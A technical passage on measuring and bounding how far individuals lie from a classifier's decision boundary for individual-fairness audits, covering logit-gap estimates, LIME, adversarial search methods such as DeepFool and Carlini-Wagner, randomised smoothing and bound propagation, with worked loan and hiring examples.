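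### The logit gap as a distance

Sharma and Paydarfar then drop the gradient and use the logit gap |z| itself as the distance, because they wanted to include distances in the training objective. Training differentiates the objective, so a gradient inside it would require second derivatives, which are slow to compute. Measuring distances in a finished network takes only one gradient per person, so leaving it out saves little computation.

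The logit gap equals the first-order estimate only if the gradient has length one, which ordinary training does not ensure. If the bank doubled all its logits, its score would be 1.2·income + 1.6·savings − 10. The boundary and every decision would stay the same, but Ana's logit gap would double from 0.2 to 0.4. Dividing by the gradient's length removes the problem, because that length doubles too.

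*FaiR-N* includes a corollary that the logit gap z approximates the distance to the boundary for people near it. The proof takes the gradient of the class probability at the boundary to be 0.25, but 0.25 is the slope of the probability with respect to z. The gradient with respect to the person's features is 0.25∇z, which has length 0.25 only if ∇z has length one, and the proof was meant to establish that.

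The paper also calls the relation between its two estimates monotonic, meaning that a larger logit gap always goes with a larger distance. This holds if the gradient length is the same for everyone, but in a deep network it varies from person to person. With g(x) = x² − 1, someone at x = 1.5 has a gap of 1.25 and is 0.5 from the boundary, while someone at x = 0.1 has a smaller gap of 0.99 but is farther from the boundary, at 0.9.

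The table compares the estimates in the examples so far.

| Case | True distance | Logit gap | First-order estimate from logits | First-order estimate from probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank's rule, score of 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 27.3 |
| Same applicant, all logits doubled | 4 | 8 | 4 | 745 |
| x² − 1 at x = 3 | 2 | 8 | 1.33 | 248 |
| x² − 1 at x = 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 4.95 | 5.80 |
| Ana, with extra credit for savings | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

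The logit gap is nearly right at x = 0.1 only because the slope happens to average about 1 between there and the boundary.

Sharma and Paydarfar report that networks trained with either estimate had similar differences between groups, but they did not compare the estimates person by person. Within one network, doubling the logits does not change the ratio of two groups' average logit gaps. That ratio is still misleading if the gradient tends to be longer for one group. Suppose two groups have the same average logit gap of 2, but the gradient has length 1 for one group and 2 for the other. If the score is roughly linear around each person, the groups' actual average distances from the boundary are about 2 and 1.

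Rescaling causes a similar problem for distances measured inside a network. The first-order formula works at any layer if that layer's outputs replace the person's features. Jiang and colleagues point out that multiplying one layer's weights by a constant and dividing the next layer's by the same constant leaves every decision of a ReLU network unchanged, but it scales the distances between the first layer's outputs and the decision boundary by that constant. They therefore divide these distances by the square root of the summed variances of the layer's outputs. The same caution applies to any similarity metric that uses learned features, such as the FACE metric of Mukherjee and colleagues.

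### Ranking people by their logit gap

A fairness audit sometimes needs only to find the people closest to the boundary. The logit gap is enough for this, whatever its units, if it ranks people in the same order as their distances to the boundary. In *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) call a network margin-consistent if its logit gap ranks inputs this way. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every radius ε, some threshold on the logit gap separates the inputs within ε of the boundary from the rest.

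They tested 32 image classifiers trained on deliberately altered images to make them resist small changes. For each of 10,000 test images, they searched for the nearest image in L∞ distance with a different label, and compared these distances with the logit gaps. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of image pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order.

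τ ranged from 0.28 to 0.85, and for 30 of the 32 networks it was at least 0.68. A value of 0.85 means that about 92% of pairs are in the right order, and 0.28 means 64%, not much better than chance. The researchers also set a threshold on the logit gap that caught 95% of the images within 8/255 of the boundary, on a scale where pixel brightness runs from 0 to 1. For the 30 networks, this threshold wrongly flagged between 12% and 33% of the images farther away. For the other two it flagged about 83% of them.

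One of those two networks was also among the most resistant to altered images, so a network's general robustness is not evidence that its logit gaps rank people correctly. Checking the ranking requires measuring some distances and comparing them with the gaps. Ngnawé and colleagues partly fixed the two weak cases by training a small additional network to predict distance, using the outputs of the original network's last hidden layer as input. They trained it on 5,000 images with estimated distances, which raised τ from 0.28 to 0.57 in one case and from 0.43 to 0.62 in the other.

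They suggest that the ranking works when the layers before the last one preserve distances up to a constant factor, at least in directions that lead straight to the boundary. A Lipschitz bound is not enough, because someone with a small gap can still be far from the boundary.

These results come from photographs and specially trained networks, so they don't show that the ranking would work in an ordinary network that scores loan applicants. Even a perfect ranking doesn't give a distance to compare with a similarity radius.

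### Local linear models for black boxes

An outside auditor may be able to query a lender's classifier but not see its gradients. Gradients are also useless for decision trees and forests. A tree's score is constant within each box of the input space, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and the first-order estimate of distance is infinite.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which explains a prediction of any classifier by fitting a simple model around it. LIME generates artificial inputs, records the classifier's output for each, and fits a linear model to the results, weighting inputs close to the person most heavily. The formula for linear rules then gives the person's distance from the linear model's boundary.

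Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019), in *Equalizing Recourse Across Groups*, used LIME to estimate how far rejected people were from acceptance, so that they could reweight the training data and narrow the differences between groups. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Draw artificial people from a normal distribution centred on the average person in the dataset, and record the classifier's decisions about them.
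2. For each real person, weight the artificial people by their closeness to that person and use a regression to select the ten most important features.
3. Fit a linear classifier to those ten features and calculate the person's distance from its boundary.
4. Repeat this with several sets of artificial people, average the distances, and divide by the range of distances among rejected people.

Because of the final division, the results show relative distances only. A regulator could not compare them with a fixed similarity radius.

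Using only ten features can also lengthen the distances. In the previous section's example of a rule with 100 equally weighted features, the applicant's Euclidean distance would rise from 0.2 to 0.63 if only ten features could change. One of the datasets that Gupta and colleagues used had 402 features.

Sampling around the average person produces few artificial people near anyone unusual, so the linear model for an unusual person depends mostly on distant cases. A linear model can also miss a boundary that surrounds the person. Suppose g(x) = x² − 1, and both the average person and the person in question are at 0. The classifier accepts people above 1 and below −1. The two sides cancel out, so the best-fitting line is flat and the model has no boundary, although the true distance is 1.

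The linear model's target also matters. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, notes that LIME fits its linear model to probabilities, although a linear model can produce values below 0 and above 1. One alternative is to fit it to logits, but the textbook objects that the coefficients then describe changes in the logits, which are further removed from the final decision than probabilities are.

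This objection matters little for measuring distance, because the boundary is where the logit gap is zero. A linear model fitted to the logits of the bank's original rule would recover the rule exactly. One fitted to the probabilities of artificial people very close to the applicant with a score of 4 would put the boundary about 27 away, the same error as before. A wider spread of artificial people would change the error, so the estimate depends on a setting unrelated to the person or the bank. Logits are unavailable if the classifier returns only decisions.

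Gupta and colleagues selected the sets of artificial people for which the linear models best reproduced the classifier's decisions. This does not check the distances. The formula for linear rules gives exact distances for one of the classifiers they tested, a logistic regression, but they reported only accuracy and the differences between groups.

### Tests of the estimate against measured distances

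In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) compared the first-order estimate with distances they found by optimisation. Their network had 12 hidden layers with smooth neurons instead of ReLUs, and it distinguished ships from planes using 200 numbers that summarised each image. For each image, they searched for the nearest point where the two classes tied. Such a search can miss the nearest point, but the results from several optimisation programs almost always agreed, and some programs found closer points than others for fewer than 5% of images.

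For images within 0.01 of the boundary, the first-order estimate was too low by a factor of about two. For images farther away, it was too low, sometimes by a factor of 20 or more. A first-order estimate of a smooth score becomes exact as the distance shrinks to zero, so an error this large at such short range suggests that the slope of this network's score changed very sharply near the boundary.

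Mouton (2024), in *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks*, later tested the estimates on convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters across a whole image. For 500 training images per network, Mouton compared the estimates with distances from a search that repeats the first-order step many times. The average estimate was too high for each of ten networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. For ten networks from another family, it was sometimes slightly above the measured average and sometimes slightly below.

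In both families, the estimate was accurate for images very close to the boundary and became less reliable farther away. Mouton notes that this partly contradicts Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, who found consistent underestimates. The direction of the error evidently depends on the network, so multiplying every estimate by a fixed factor would not help.

Linear estimates of the distance to the boundary may be more accurate for larger networks. In *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019) trained ReLU networks of different widths to classify handwritten digits as odd or even, using ten numbers to describe each image. They started from 200 test images, moved along the gradient and checked where the score reached zero. The linear prediction was typically accurate even for a network with 938 parameters, and it improved at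 13,623 parameters and again at 6.4 million.

All 200 images lay between the boundary of one network and the boundary of an average of networks trained from different random starting points. These two boundaries were usually close together, so the images were close to the boundary, where a first-order estimate works best. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the accuracy of estimates for people farther away. Size can't be the whole explanation either, because the network that Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested had about 1.6 million weights, far more than two of the three networks here, and its estimates were much worse. It was also deeper and had 20 times as many inputs.

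### Following the gradient to a crossing

The first-order estimate's lengths were unreliable, but Yousefzadeh and O'Leary found its direction useful. When they moved from each image in that direction until the two classes had equal scores, the distance moved was on average 1.06 times the shortest distance they had found.

The procedure takes little computation because it searches along a single line. It moves outward in steps until the decision changes, then repeatedly halves the interval that contains the change. If the steps are too long, the line may cross the boundary twice between two checks, and the search will miss both crossings. A Lipschitz constant for the network can be used to calculate how close together the checks need to be.

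For Ana under the rule with extra credit, the line runs in the direction (0.6, 0.8). The neuron switches on at a distance of 0.125 along it, and the score reaches zero at 0.167. The true distance to the boundary is 0.158, so this crossing overestimates it by about 5%, while the plain estimate of 0.2 overestimates it by 26%.

For 7% of the images, the line left the range of valid images before it reached the boundary. For a loan applicant, the equivalent would be a line that leads to negative savings or an age of 240. These cases require a search that stays within the limits on each feature.

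The angle between the gradient and the direction of the nearest boundary point also tended to be larger for images farther from the boundary. This may change the length only slightly, but it matters for recourse because the direction determines which features a rejected person would have to change and by how much.

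## Upper bounds from searching for a changed decision

The distance from a person to any input with a different decision is an upper bound on that person's boundary distance, because the straight line between them crosses the decision boundary. Ben gets the loan, Ana doesn't, and they are 0.5 apart, so Ana's boundary distance is at most 0.5. Unlike a first-order estimate, which can be too high or too low, this bound is never too low.

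Bisection, the repeated halving from the previous section, tightens the bound. Between Ana and Ben, it converges to the crossing at savings of 3.25, which lowers the bound to 0.25. Ana's true distance is 0.2, and finding it requires an input that lies in a direction where the boundary is closer to Ana than it is in Ben's direction.

If a search finds a possible person within the similarity radius who gets a different decision, the classifier fails the fairness test for the original person, and the auditor can cite the found person's features as proof. A search that finds nobody may have missed such a person, and ruling that out requires a proof.

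Most search methods come from security research, where a slightly altered input that changes a classifier's decision is called an adversarial example. Faster searches usually give looser bounds. Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) accept looser bounds in *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* because they need bounds for a very large number of points.

### DeepFool's repeated linearisation

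Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, repeat the first-order step from the previous section:

1. Compute the logit gap and its gradient at the current point.
2. Move to the nearest point where the straight-line approximation puts the gap at zero.
3. Repeat from there until the decision changes.
4. Lengthen the total change by 2%, because the steps often converge on the boundary without crossing it.

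With more than two classes, each round moves towards the class with the smallest first-order estimate.

For the earlier classifier with gap x² − 1, the steps from x = 3 lead to 1.67, 1.13 and 1.008. Lengthening the total change by 2% gives x = 0.968, where the classifier rejects. The bound is therefore 2.03, close to the true distance of 2, whereas the single first-order estimate was 1.33.

DeepFool is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. It is greedy, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that it may miss the nearest point. From x = 0.1, the first step goes to 5.05. The classifier accepts that point, so the search stops with a bound of 4.95, although the true distance is 0.9. Bisecting the line back to 0.1 finds the crossing at 1, which lowers the bound to the true distance. For Ana, under the rule with extra credit for savings, the search also stops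 after one step, and bisection then gives the same crossing at 0.167 as in the previous section.

A weak search can reverse which of two networks appears harder to fool. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step that changes every pixel by the same amount. They measured each change relative to the length of the image vector. The single-step method needed average changes of 3.5% for CaffeNet and 4.7% for GoogLeNet, so GoogLeNet seemed harder to fool. DeepFool needed only 0.27% for CaffeNet and 0.19% for GoogLeNet, which puts GoogLeNet's images closer to the boundary.

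### Carlini and Wagner's penalised search

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, look for a short change and a changed decision at the same time. They minimise

‖δ‖² + c·max(0, gap at x + δ)

where the gap is the amount by which the highest score among the other classes exceeds the score of the class they are aiming for. The second term is zero once the decision has changed. The constant c sets how much a changed decision is worth compared with a short change.

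Under the bank's original rule, moving Ana a distance t along the gradient reduces her gap from 0.2 to 0.2 − t. The search therefore minimises t² + c·max(0, 0.2 − t). With c = 0.2, the minimum is at t = 0.1, which leaves her on the rejected side. With c = 0.4 or more, the minimum is at exactly t = 0.2.

In a deep network, a large c makes the search follow whichever direction closes the gap fastest, even if the resulting change is large. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, trying 20 values with up to 10,000 gradient steps for each. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), a paper on a software library, describes the method as a loop that adjusts c and keeps the closest success so far. To avoid getting stuck in a local minimum, Carlini and Wagner also restart from random points no farther from the original image than the closest success.

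They compared seven versions of the second term, and the worst produced changes about three times as long as the best. The worst used cross-entropy, a common training loss based on the softmax probabilities. Its gradient was about 500,000 times larger at the nearest changed decision than at the original image, so no single value of c worked for the whole search. The version they chose uses logits, which avoid the flattening that also makes first-order estimates from probabilities inaccurate.

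On 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Carlini and Wagner found changed decisions at an average distance of 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool. The corresponding averages were 1.36 and 2.11 on MNIST, and 0.32 and 0.91 on ImageNet. DeepFool's average bound on CIFAR-10 was therefore at least five times the average true distance. At a similarity radius of 0.5, someone who mistook the bounds for distances would pass a typical CIFAR-10 image using DeepFool but fail it using Carlini and Wagner's search. Their search typically took 10 to 100 times as long as earlier methods.

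### Searching with decisions alone

An auditor who sees only a lender's decisions can still look for a counterfactual, an altered version of a rejected applicant that the lender would accept. The search starts from any input the lender accepts, such as a real applicant, and moves it closer to the rejected applicant.

An early method, the Boundary Attack by Brendel and colleagues, tries random moves and throws away those that lose the changed decision. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) uses the discarded moves as well, because they also carry information about where the boundary lies. Each round has four steps:

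1. Bisect the line between the person and the current input to get a point on the boundary.
2. Make many tiny random changes to that point and record the decisions.
3. Average the changes, reversing those that lost the changed decision. The average points roughly at right angles to the boundary, into the region with the other decision.
4. Take a step in that direction and return to the bisection.

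According to *PopSkipJump* (2021), the step length in round t is the current distance divided by √t, and the number of random changes grows with √t. If gradients are available, they can replace the random changes, as in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021).

This search can move along the boundary, which bisection alone cannot do. Under the rule with extra credit, if the search starts at Ana's crossing at 0.167 and estimates the direction perfectly, one round shortens the distance to 0.160 and a second to 0.159, close to the true 0.158. The method also works for decision forests, which have no useful gradients.

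### Why random directions fail

A simpler idea is to alter a person in random directions until the decision changes. This works badly when there are many features.

Suppose the boundary is flat and at distance r. A step of length one in a random direction moves towards or away from the boundary only by its component v along the shortest path. A line in that direction, followed both ways, therefore meets the boundary at distance r/|v|. With d features, v is approximately normal with mean zero and standard deviation 1/√d, so the median of |v| is about 0.674/√d. The median distance along a random line is then

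r·√d / 0.674 ≈ 1.48·√d·r

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). The square root of 3,072 is about 55.4, so the median distance is about 82 times the true distance. Even the best of a million random directions would typically give 11 times the true distance. For a loan application with 20 features, the median is between six and seven times the true distance.

In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved that the distance grows with √d for boundaries that are flat or curve little enough. They also considered searching for the best direction within a random subspace of m dimensions. This gives roughly √(d/m) times the true distance, so a subspace with 1% of the dimensions would give about ten times the true distance. Their experiments with deep image classifiers matched these predictions closely.

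Pictures of the boundary can mislead in the same way. The survey *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) shows two-dimensional slices in which the boundary looks far away along random directions, but much closer, and sometimes strongly curved, when the slice is chosen to include directions that change the decision.

If an auditor randomly alters an applicant's features a thousand times and the decision never changes, the auditor has learned little about how far away the nearest different decision is. Random changes are useful in HopSkipJumpAttack because the method makes them at the decision boundary, where about half of all tiny changes alter the decision.

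### How the boundary bends around real images

In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) measured the boundary's shape around 100 CIFAR-10 images. For each image they searched for the nearest changed decision, then repeated the search at right angles to every direction already found, until they had 50 directions.

The paper compares two networks of the same design, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. Both networks classified all 100 images correctly. The table shows how many images had a changed decision within each Euclidean distance, calculated from the accuracies in the paper's appendix.

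| Distance | Ordinary, nearest direction | Ordinary, tenth direction | Adversarial, nearest direction | Adversarial, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

Adversarial training raised the median distance from just over 0.1 to somewhere between 0.5 and 1. The paper's abstract says that distances and curvatures both fell after adversarial training, but its results show that distances grew and only curvature fell.

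Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, found a related pattern by running DeepFool after every pass through the training data. During ordinary training, the average distance to the decision boundary peaked after the first pass and then declined, even while the network's accuracy on new images was still improving. Adversarial training greatly reduced the decline. DeepFool gives only upper bounds on these distances, but a search that became less effective during training would have made the measured distances longer, so it cannot explain the decline.

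Paiton and colleagues measured curvature around 50 of the images. Curvature in a given direction is one divided by the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary there, so a flat boundary has zero curvature. They used networks with smooth neurons because the calculation needs second derivatives. At every boundary point they examined, the boundary bent one way in some directions and the opposite way in others. The boundary was more curved within the subspaces their searches had found than within random ones, and flatter after adversarial training.

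They checked their curvature formula on spheres, where the true curvature is known. On a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1, every curvature is 1, but a formula from earlier work was wrong by about 150 on average. Some older curvature measurements may therefore be unreliable.

The searches found 50 directions for every image, so the boundary must bend. If the boundary with another class were flat, every direction at right angles to the shortest path would run parallel to it and never reach it. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so each image has at most nine such boundaries, and if all nine were flat, the searches could find at most nine directions. A flat approximation may still estimate the distance to the nearest point well, but it cannot describe the many other directions that lead to a changed decision.

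Adversarial training does not necessarily make first-order estimates more accurate. It flattens the boundary, but it also increases the distance to it, so the slope of the score can change more between the input and the boundary. The estimate can therefore be wrong even when the boundary is flat. For example, if a classifier with two features has the gap x² − 1, where x is the first feature, its boundary is two straight lines, but the estimate from x = 0.1 is more than five times the true distance.

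### Searching in a fairness metric

The searches described so far minimise Euclidean distance, which for images means pixel distance. A fairness audit should minimise the similarity metric instead. If a matrix K defines the metric, each DeepFool step moves along K⁻¹∇z rather than ∇z, and the squared metric replaces ‖δ‖² in Carlini and Wagner's method. If the metric ignores a feature, K has no inverse, but Carlini and Wagner's method still works because changes to that feature add no penalty.

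Maity, Xue and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical inference for individual fairness*, turned such a search into a statistical test. It needs people whose correct outcome y is known, and a loss that measures how wrong the classifier's prediction is:

1. Start at a person's features x.
2. For a fixed number of steps, change the features in the direction that most quickly increases loss − λ·d²(X, x), where X is the current point, d is the similarity metric and λ sets the penalty for moving away.
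3. Divide the loss at the end by the loss at the start.
4. Average this ratio over n people and subtract 1.645 standard deviations divided by √n.
5. Call the classifier unfair if the result exceeds 1.25.

The subtraction allows for chance and, in large samples, limits the probability of wrongly calling a classifier unfair to 5%. The threshold comes from the four-fifths rule in American employment guidelines, under which each group's selection rate should be at least four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Maity and colleagues invert this ratio and let the loss rise by at most a factor of 5/4.

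They tested networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. Removing incomplete records left data on 45,222 people. They fitted models that predicted race and sex from the other features, and their metric ignored the directions those models used. The table gives averages over ten random splits of the data, with 500 search steps per person.

| Network | Balanced accuracy | Test value | Runs judged unfair |
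|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 81.7% | 3.68 | 10 of 10 |
| Sensitive directions removed from the data | 82.5% | 1.66 | 9 of 10 |
| Trained for group fairness | 80.0% | 5.71 | 10 of 10 |
| Trained for individual fairness | 76.5% | 1.02 | 0 of 10 |

The network trained for group fairness had almost no average difference in error rates between men and women, but the worst individual fairness of the four. The last network's good result is less surprising because its training used a closely related search and the same kind of metric as the evaluation.

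The loss ratio does not measure distance from the boundary. Suppose an applicant who would repay has a score of 4 under the bank's original rule. If the search lowers the score to 3.7, the chance of acceptance under the logistic lottery falls only from 98.2% to 97.6%, but the loss rises by 35% because it was so small at first. The applicant is still far from the boundary but would push the average towards a finding of unfairness. Maity and colleagues also offer a version that compares error rates before and after the search, so only changed decisions affect it. This version led to nearly the same conclusions on the census data.

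The test can also miss unfairness. It passed the unfair networks when the search took too few steps. In a simulation with two features, the metric ignored one of them, so a fair classifier should have given that feature no weight, but the test passed classifiers with a weight of up to about 1.5 on it. Rotating the ignored direction by 5° or 10°, to imitate a slightly wrong metric, made the test reject more of the classifiers that relied heavily on the other feature.

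Maity and colleagues consider the search most suitable for internal investigators because it uses gradients. When the radius is very small, an investigator with gradients does not need to search. *fAux* (2022) points out that, at such a radius, limiting how much the output can change near a person amounts to limiting the length of the gradient.

### Signs that a search has failed

**Different starts can give different bounds.** With the gap x² − 1, a decision-only search for the person at 0.1 finds the boundary at 1 if it starts from an accepted input on the right, and at −1 if it starts from one on the left. The resulting bounds, 0.9 and 1.1, are both valid, and the auditor should keep the smaller one. A wide spread among the bounds suggests that more starts would lower the smallest one further. Agreement is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that the bound is close to the true distance, because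 every start may have missed the same nearby point.

**The gradients vanish.** At x = 0 the same classifier has a slope of zero, so DeepFool has no direction to follow. Burfitt and colleagues found that gradients far from the boundary often shrank to zero in networks trained well past their best performance on new data. Carlini and Wagner traced a similar failure to defensive distillation, a training method meant to protect against adversarial examples. Distillation made the logits about 80 times larger on average, so the gradients of the probabilities rounded to zero. DeepFool failed on these networks, but Carlini and Wagner's own search, which used the logits, succeeded.

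A failed search gives no upper bound, so an auditor should not record it as a long distance. Leaving out people whose searches failed can also distort the average distance, because the search may fail more often for people far from the boundary. When DeepFool failed on an image, Mickisch and colleagues added random noise to the image and tried again until the search succeeded. Another option is a search that uses only the classifier's decisions and so needs no gradients.

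**The point found may not describe a possible person.** A crossing at an impossible input is not evidence about real people. Paiton and colleagues discarded crossings with pixel values outside the valid range. For the ordinary CIFAR-10 network, this removed up to 60% of the sampled directions in some subspaces. Carlini and Wagner avoid the problem by searching over a variable that always maps to valid pixel values. They then round each pixel to a whole-number brightness and, if rounding degrades the result, adjust pixels one at a time.

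An auditor who rounds or clips a result must query the classifier again and remeasure the distance. Suppose the bank records income and savings only in whole thousands of dollars. Ana's nearest boundary point under the original rule, (4.12, 3.16), then doesn't describe a possible applicant. The nearest possible applicants who get the loan are at (4.1, 3.2) and (4.2, 3.1), both about 0.224 away. At a similarity radius of 0.21, Ana fails the test if it includes every point in the plane but passes if it includes only applicants the bank could record.

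## Lower bounds and fairness proofs

To prove that a person passes a fairness test, an auditor needs a certified radius, a distance within which the decision provably cannot change. Suppose a proof gives a radius of 0.12 and a search finds a changed decision at a distance of 0.17. The person then passes the test at a similarity radius of 0.1 and fails at 0.2, but the result at 0.15 is unknown. This gap can be narrowed by a better proof that raises the lower bound or a better search that finds a changed decision closer to the person.

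### Dividing the logit gap by a Lipschitz constant

The lower bound that a fair lottery's probabilities place on boundary distance has a counterpart for logit gaps. If the logit gap z has Lipschitz constant L, then

boundary distance of x ≥ |z(x)| / L

The bank's original rule has L = 1, so the bound for Ana is 0.2, her exact distance. Under the rule with extra credit for savings, the gap is steepest where the extra neuron is on. Its gradient there is (0.6, 1.8), which has length 1.90, so the bound is 0.2/1.90 ≈ 0.105. This is lower than Ana's true distance of 0.158 because the bound uses the steepest slope for the whole path to the boundary, while most of her path runs through the region where the slope is 1.

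Finding the smallest valid L for a deep network is hard, but the product of the layers' norms is always a valid L. A layer's norm is the largest factor by which its weights can lengthen a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two inputs, so the network cannot increase a distance by a factor larger than the product of these norms.

The product is usually far too large because it is calculated as if every layer stretched the same change by its maximum. Suppose the bank adds two layers before its original rule. The first multiplies income by 10 and savings by 0.1, and the second does the reverse. Together they leave both values unchanged, so Ana's distance is still 0.2. But each layer has norm 10, so the product is 100 and the bound falls to 0.002. The product also doesn't account for neurons that are off and pass nothing on. These errors multiply with depth, so if each of ten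 layers contributes a factor twice as large as it should, the bound is about 1,000 times too small.

Calculating L only from the slopes near the person can tighten the bound. If L is valid within distance r of x, the certified radius is the smaller of r and |z(x)|/L. L must also be measured in the same metric as the distance. If that metric gives zero weight to a feature the network uses, no finite L exists, so this method can't provide a bound.

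### Averaging the decision over random noise

Randomised smoothing does not use the network's internal structure. The form that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter introduced in 2019 adds Gaussian noise to a person's features many times, records the original classifier's decision each time, and returns the most common one. This procedure defines a new classifier, called the smoothed classifier.

Suppose there are two classes, the noise has standard deviation σ in every feature, and the most common decision has probability p. The smoothed classifier's decision then cannot change within a Euclidean distance of

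σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p at least 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64.

The formula comes from the worst case among all original classifiers that give the same decision on 90% of the noisy copies. As the person moves, that share falls fastest if the classifier's boundary is flat and the person heads straight for it. A flat boundary that leaves 90% of the noise on one side is 1.28 standard deviations away, a distance of 0.64 here, and the share falls to one half when the person reaches it.

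The bound is therefore exact for a flat boundary. With σ = 0.5, the bank's original rule rejects 65.5% of Ana's noisy copies, so the bound is 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.655) ≈ 0.2.

The certified radius applies to the smoothed classifier, though, as *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* (Brau, Rossolini and colleagues, 2023) points out. Suppose a classifier with one feature accepts only people between 0.04 and 0.06. Someone at 0 is 0.04 from the boundary. With σ = 0.5, 1.6% of this person's noisy copies land in the accepted interval, so the certified radius is about 1.07. The smoothed classifier rejects everyone within that distance, but the original does not. If a lender smooths its classifier for an audit but makes decisions with the original, the audit's proof does not cover those decisions.

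The probability p also has to be estimated by sampling. If 90% of 100,000 noisy copies get the same decision, a standard bound on sampling error gives p ≥ 0.894 with 99.9% confidence, which lowers the radius from 0.64 to 0.62. Even if all 100,000 agree, the radius cannot exceed about 1.9 at that confidence. More noise can give larger radii, but it blurs differences between people that the lender may have good reason to use.

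### Smoothing under a similarity metric

*Individual Fairness Revisited* (Yeom and Fredrikson, 2020) uses smoothing to satisfy Dwork and colleagues' original condition. Its classifier returns the probability of each decision rather than the most common decision, so it is a fair lottery.

They proved that the right amount of noise makes any two-class classifier fair under any Euclidean metric with positive weights on the features. The worst case is again a flat boundary. As a person moves towards it, their chance of acceptance changes at a rate of at most 1/(σ√(2π)), the peak of the normal density. This maximum equals 1, the limit set by the fairness condition, when σ is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. With this noise, the bank's rule gives Ana a 31% chance of a loan and Ben 69%. The difference of 0.38 is within the 0.5 that the metric allows.

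If the metric is the square root of the weighted sum of squared differences, a feature with weight w needs noise with standard deviation 1/√(2πw). A weight of 0.01 requires a standard deviation of about 4, and no finite standard deviation is enough for a weight of zero. A lender that wants the metric to ignore sex or race would therefore have to remove that feature from the classifier or average over all its values.

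Yeom and Fredrikson also proved a version of the result for other norms, using noise whose density falls exponentially with distance in the chosen metric. This version worked less well in practice because the noise more often produces copies of a person's data that are very different from the original.

The experiments smoothed networks with two hidden layers of 128 neurons, using 100,000 noisy copies per person. With that many copies, the chances given to any two people have at least a 99.98% probability of satisfying the condition to within 0.01. On three datasets, about income, reoffending and involvement in shootings, the unsmoothed networks were within 1.5 percentage points of a logistic regression's accuracy, so there was little to gain from using a network. On the fourth, about detecting epileptic seizures from brain recordings, the network reached 96.6% and the logistic regression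 82.2%. Gaussian smoothing lowered the network's accuracy on this dataset by at most 0.2 points under the L1 and L2 metrics.

These accuracies come from assigning each person their most likely class, which turns the randomized classifier back into a hard one and, as Yeom and Fredrikson note, breaks the fairness condition. They therefore also report the average probability given to the correct class, which is the expected accuracy when each person's class is drawn at random and the fairness condition holds.

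A more serious objection to the metric in these experiments is that its weights were proportional to those of a logistic regression trained on the same data. If race helped to predict the outcome, the metric would put people of different races far apart and so permit different treatment.

Yeom and Fredrikson instead suggest starting from a model and finding the smallest metric under which it is fair, so that people can discuss whether that metric is reasonable. For a linear score, the smallest weighted metric is found by multiplying the difference in each feature by the absolute value of that feature's weight, then adding the results. For the bank's score, this is 0.6 times the difference in income plus 0.8 times the difference in savings. The bank would then have to defend the view that a dollar of savings matters a third more than a dollar of income.

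### Bound propagation

Bound propagation can prove that the original network makes the same decision for everyone whose features fall within given ranges. It starts with those ranges and calculates, layer by layer, bounds on the values each neuron can take. The proof succeeds if the bounds on the final score are both on the same side of zero.

Kim, Wang and Wang (2024), in *FairQuant*, give a small hiring network as an example. Its inputs are an interview score from 1 to 5, years of experience from 0 to 5, and gender. For a woman, the two hidden neurons compute

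- a = 2·interview + 1.2·experience
- b = −0.2·interview + 0.4·experience

For a man, a is 0.5 higher and b is 0.7 higher. The output is 0.2·max(0, a) − max(0, b), and the firm makes an offer if the output is positive.

Suppose a woman has an interview score of 4 and 2 years of experience, and each number can vary by up to 1. Then a lies between 7.2 and 13.6, and b between −0.6 and 0.6. The output is at least 0.2 × 7.2 − 0.6 = 0.84, so she gets an offer whenever both numbers stay within 1 of their original values. Her certified radius in L∞ is therefore at least 1.

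If each number can vary by up to 2, within the limits of the scales, a is at least 4 and b at most 1.2. The lower bound on the output is now 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, which doesn't prove that the output stays positive. The actual minimum is higher, at 0.56, because a is lowest for a woman with no experience and b is highest for a woman with four years, so nobody can have both values.

Symbolic methods avoid much of this error by keeping each neuron's dependence on the inputs. Neuron b can be on or off in this range, so its output is not a linear function, but it lies between two parallel lines, 0.545·b and 0.545·b + 0.545. Substituting the upper line gives

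output ≥ 0.509·interview + 0.022·experience − 0.545

The minimum is about 0.47, at an interview score of 2 and no experience. This proves that the decision cannot change within a radius of 2.

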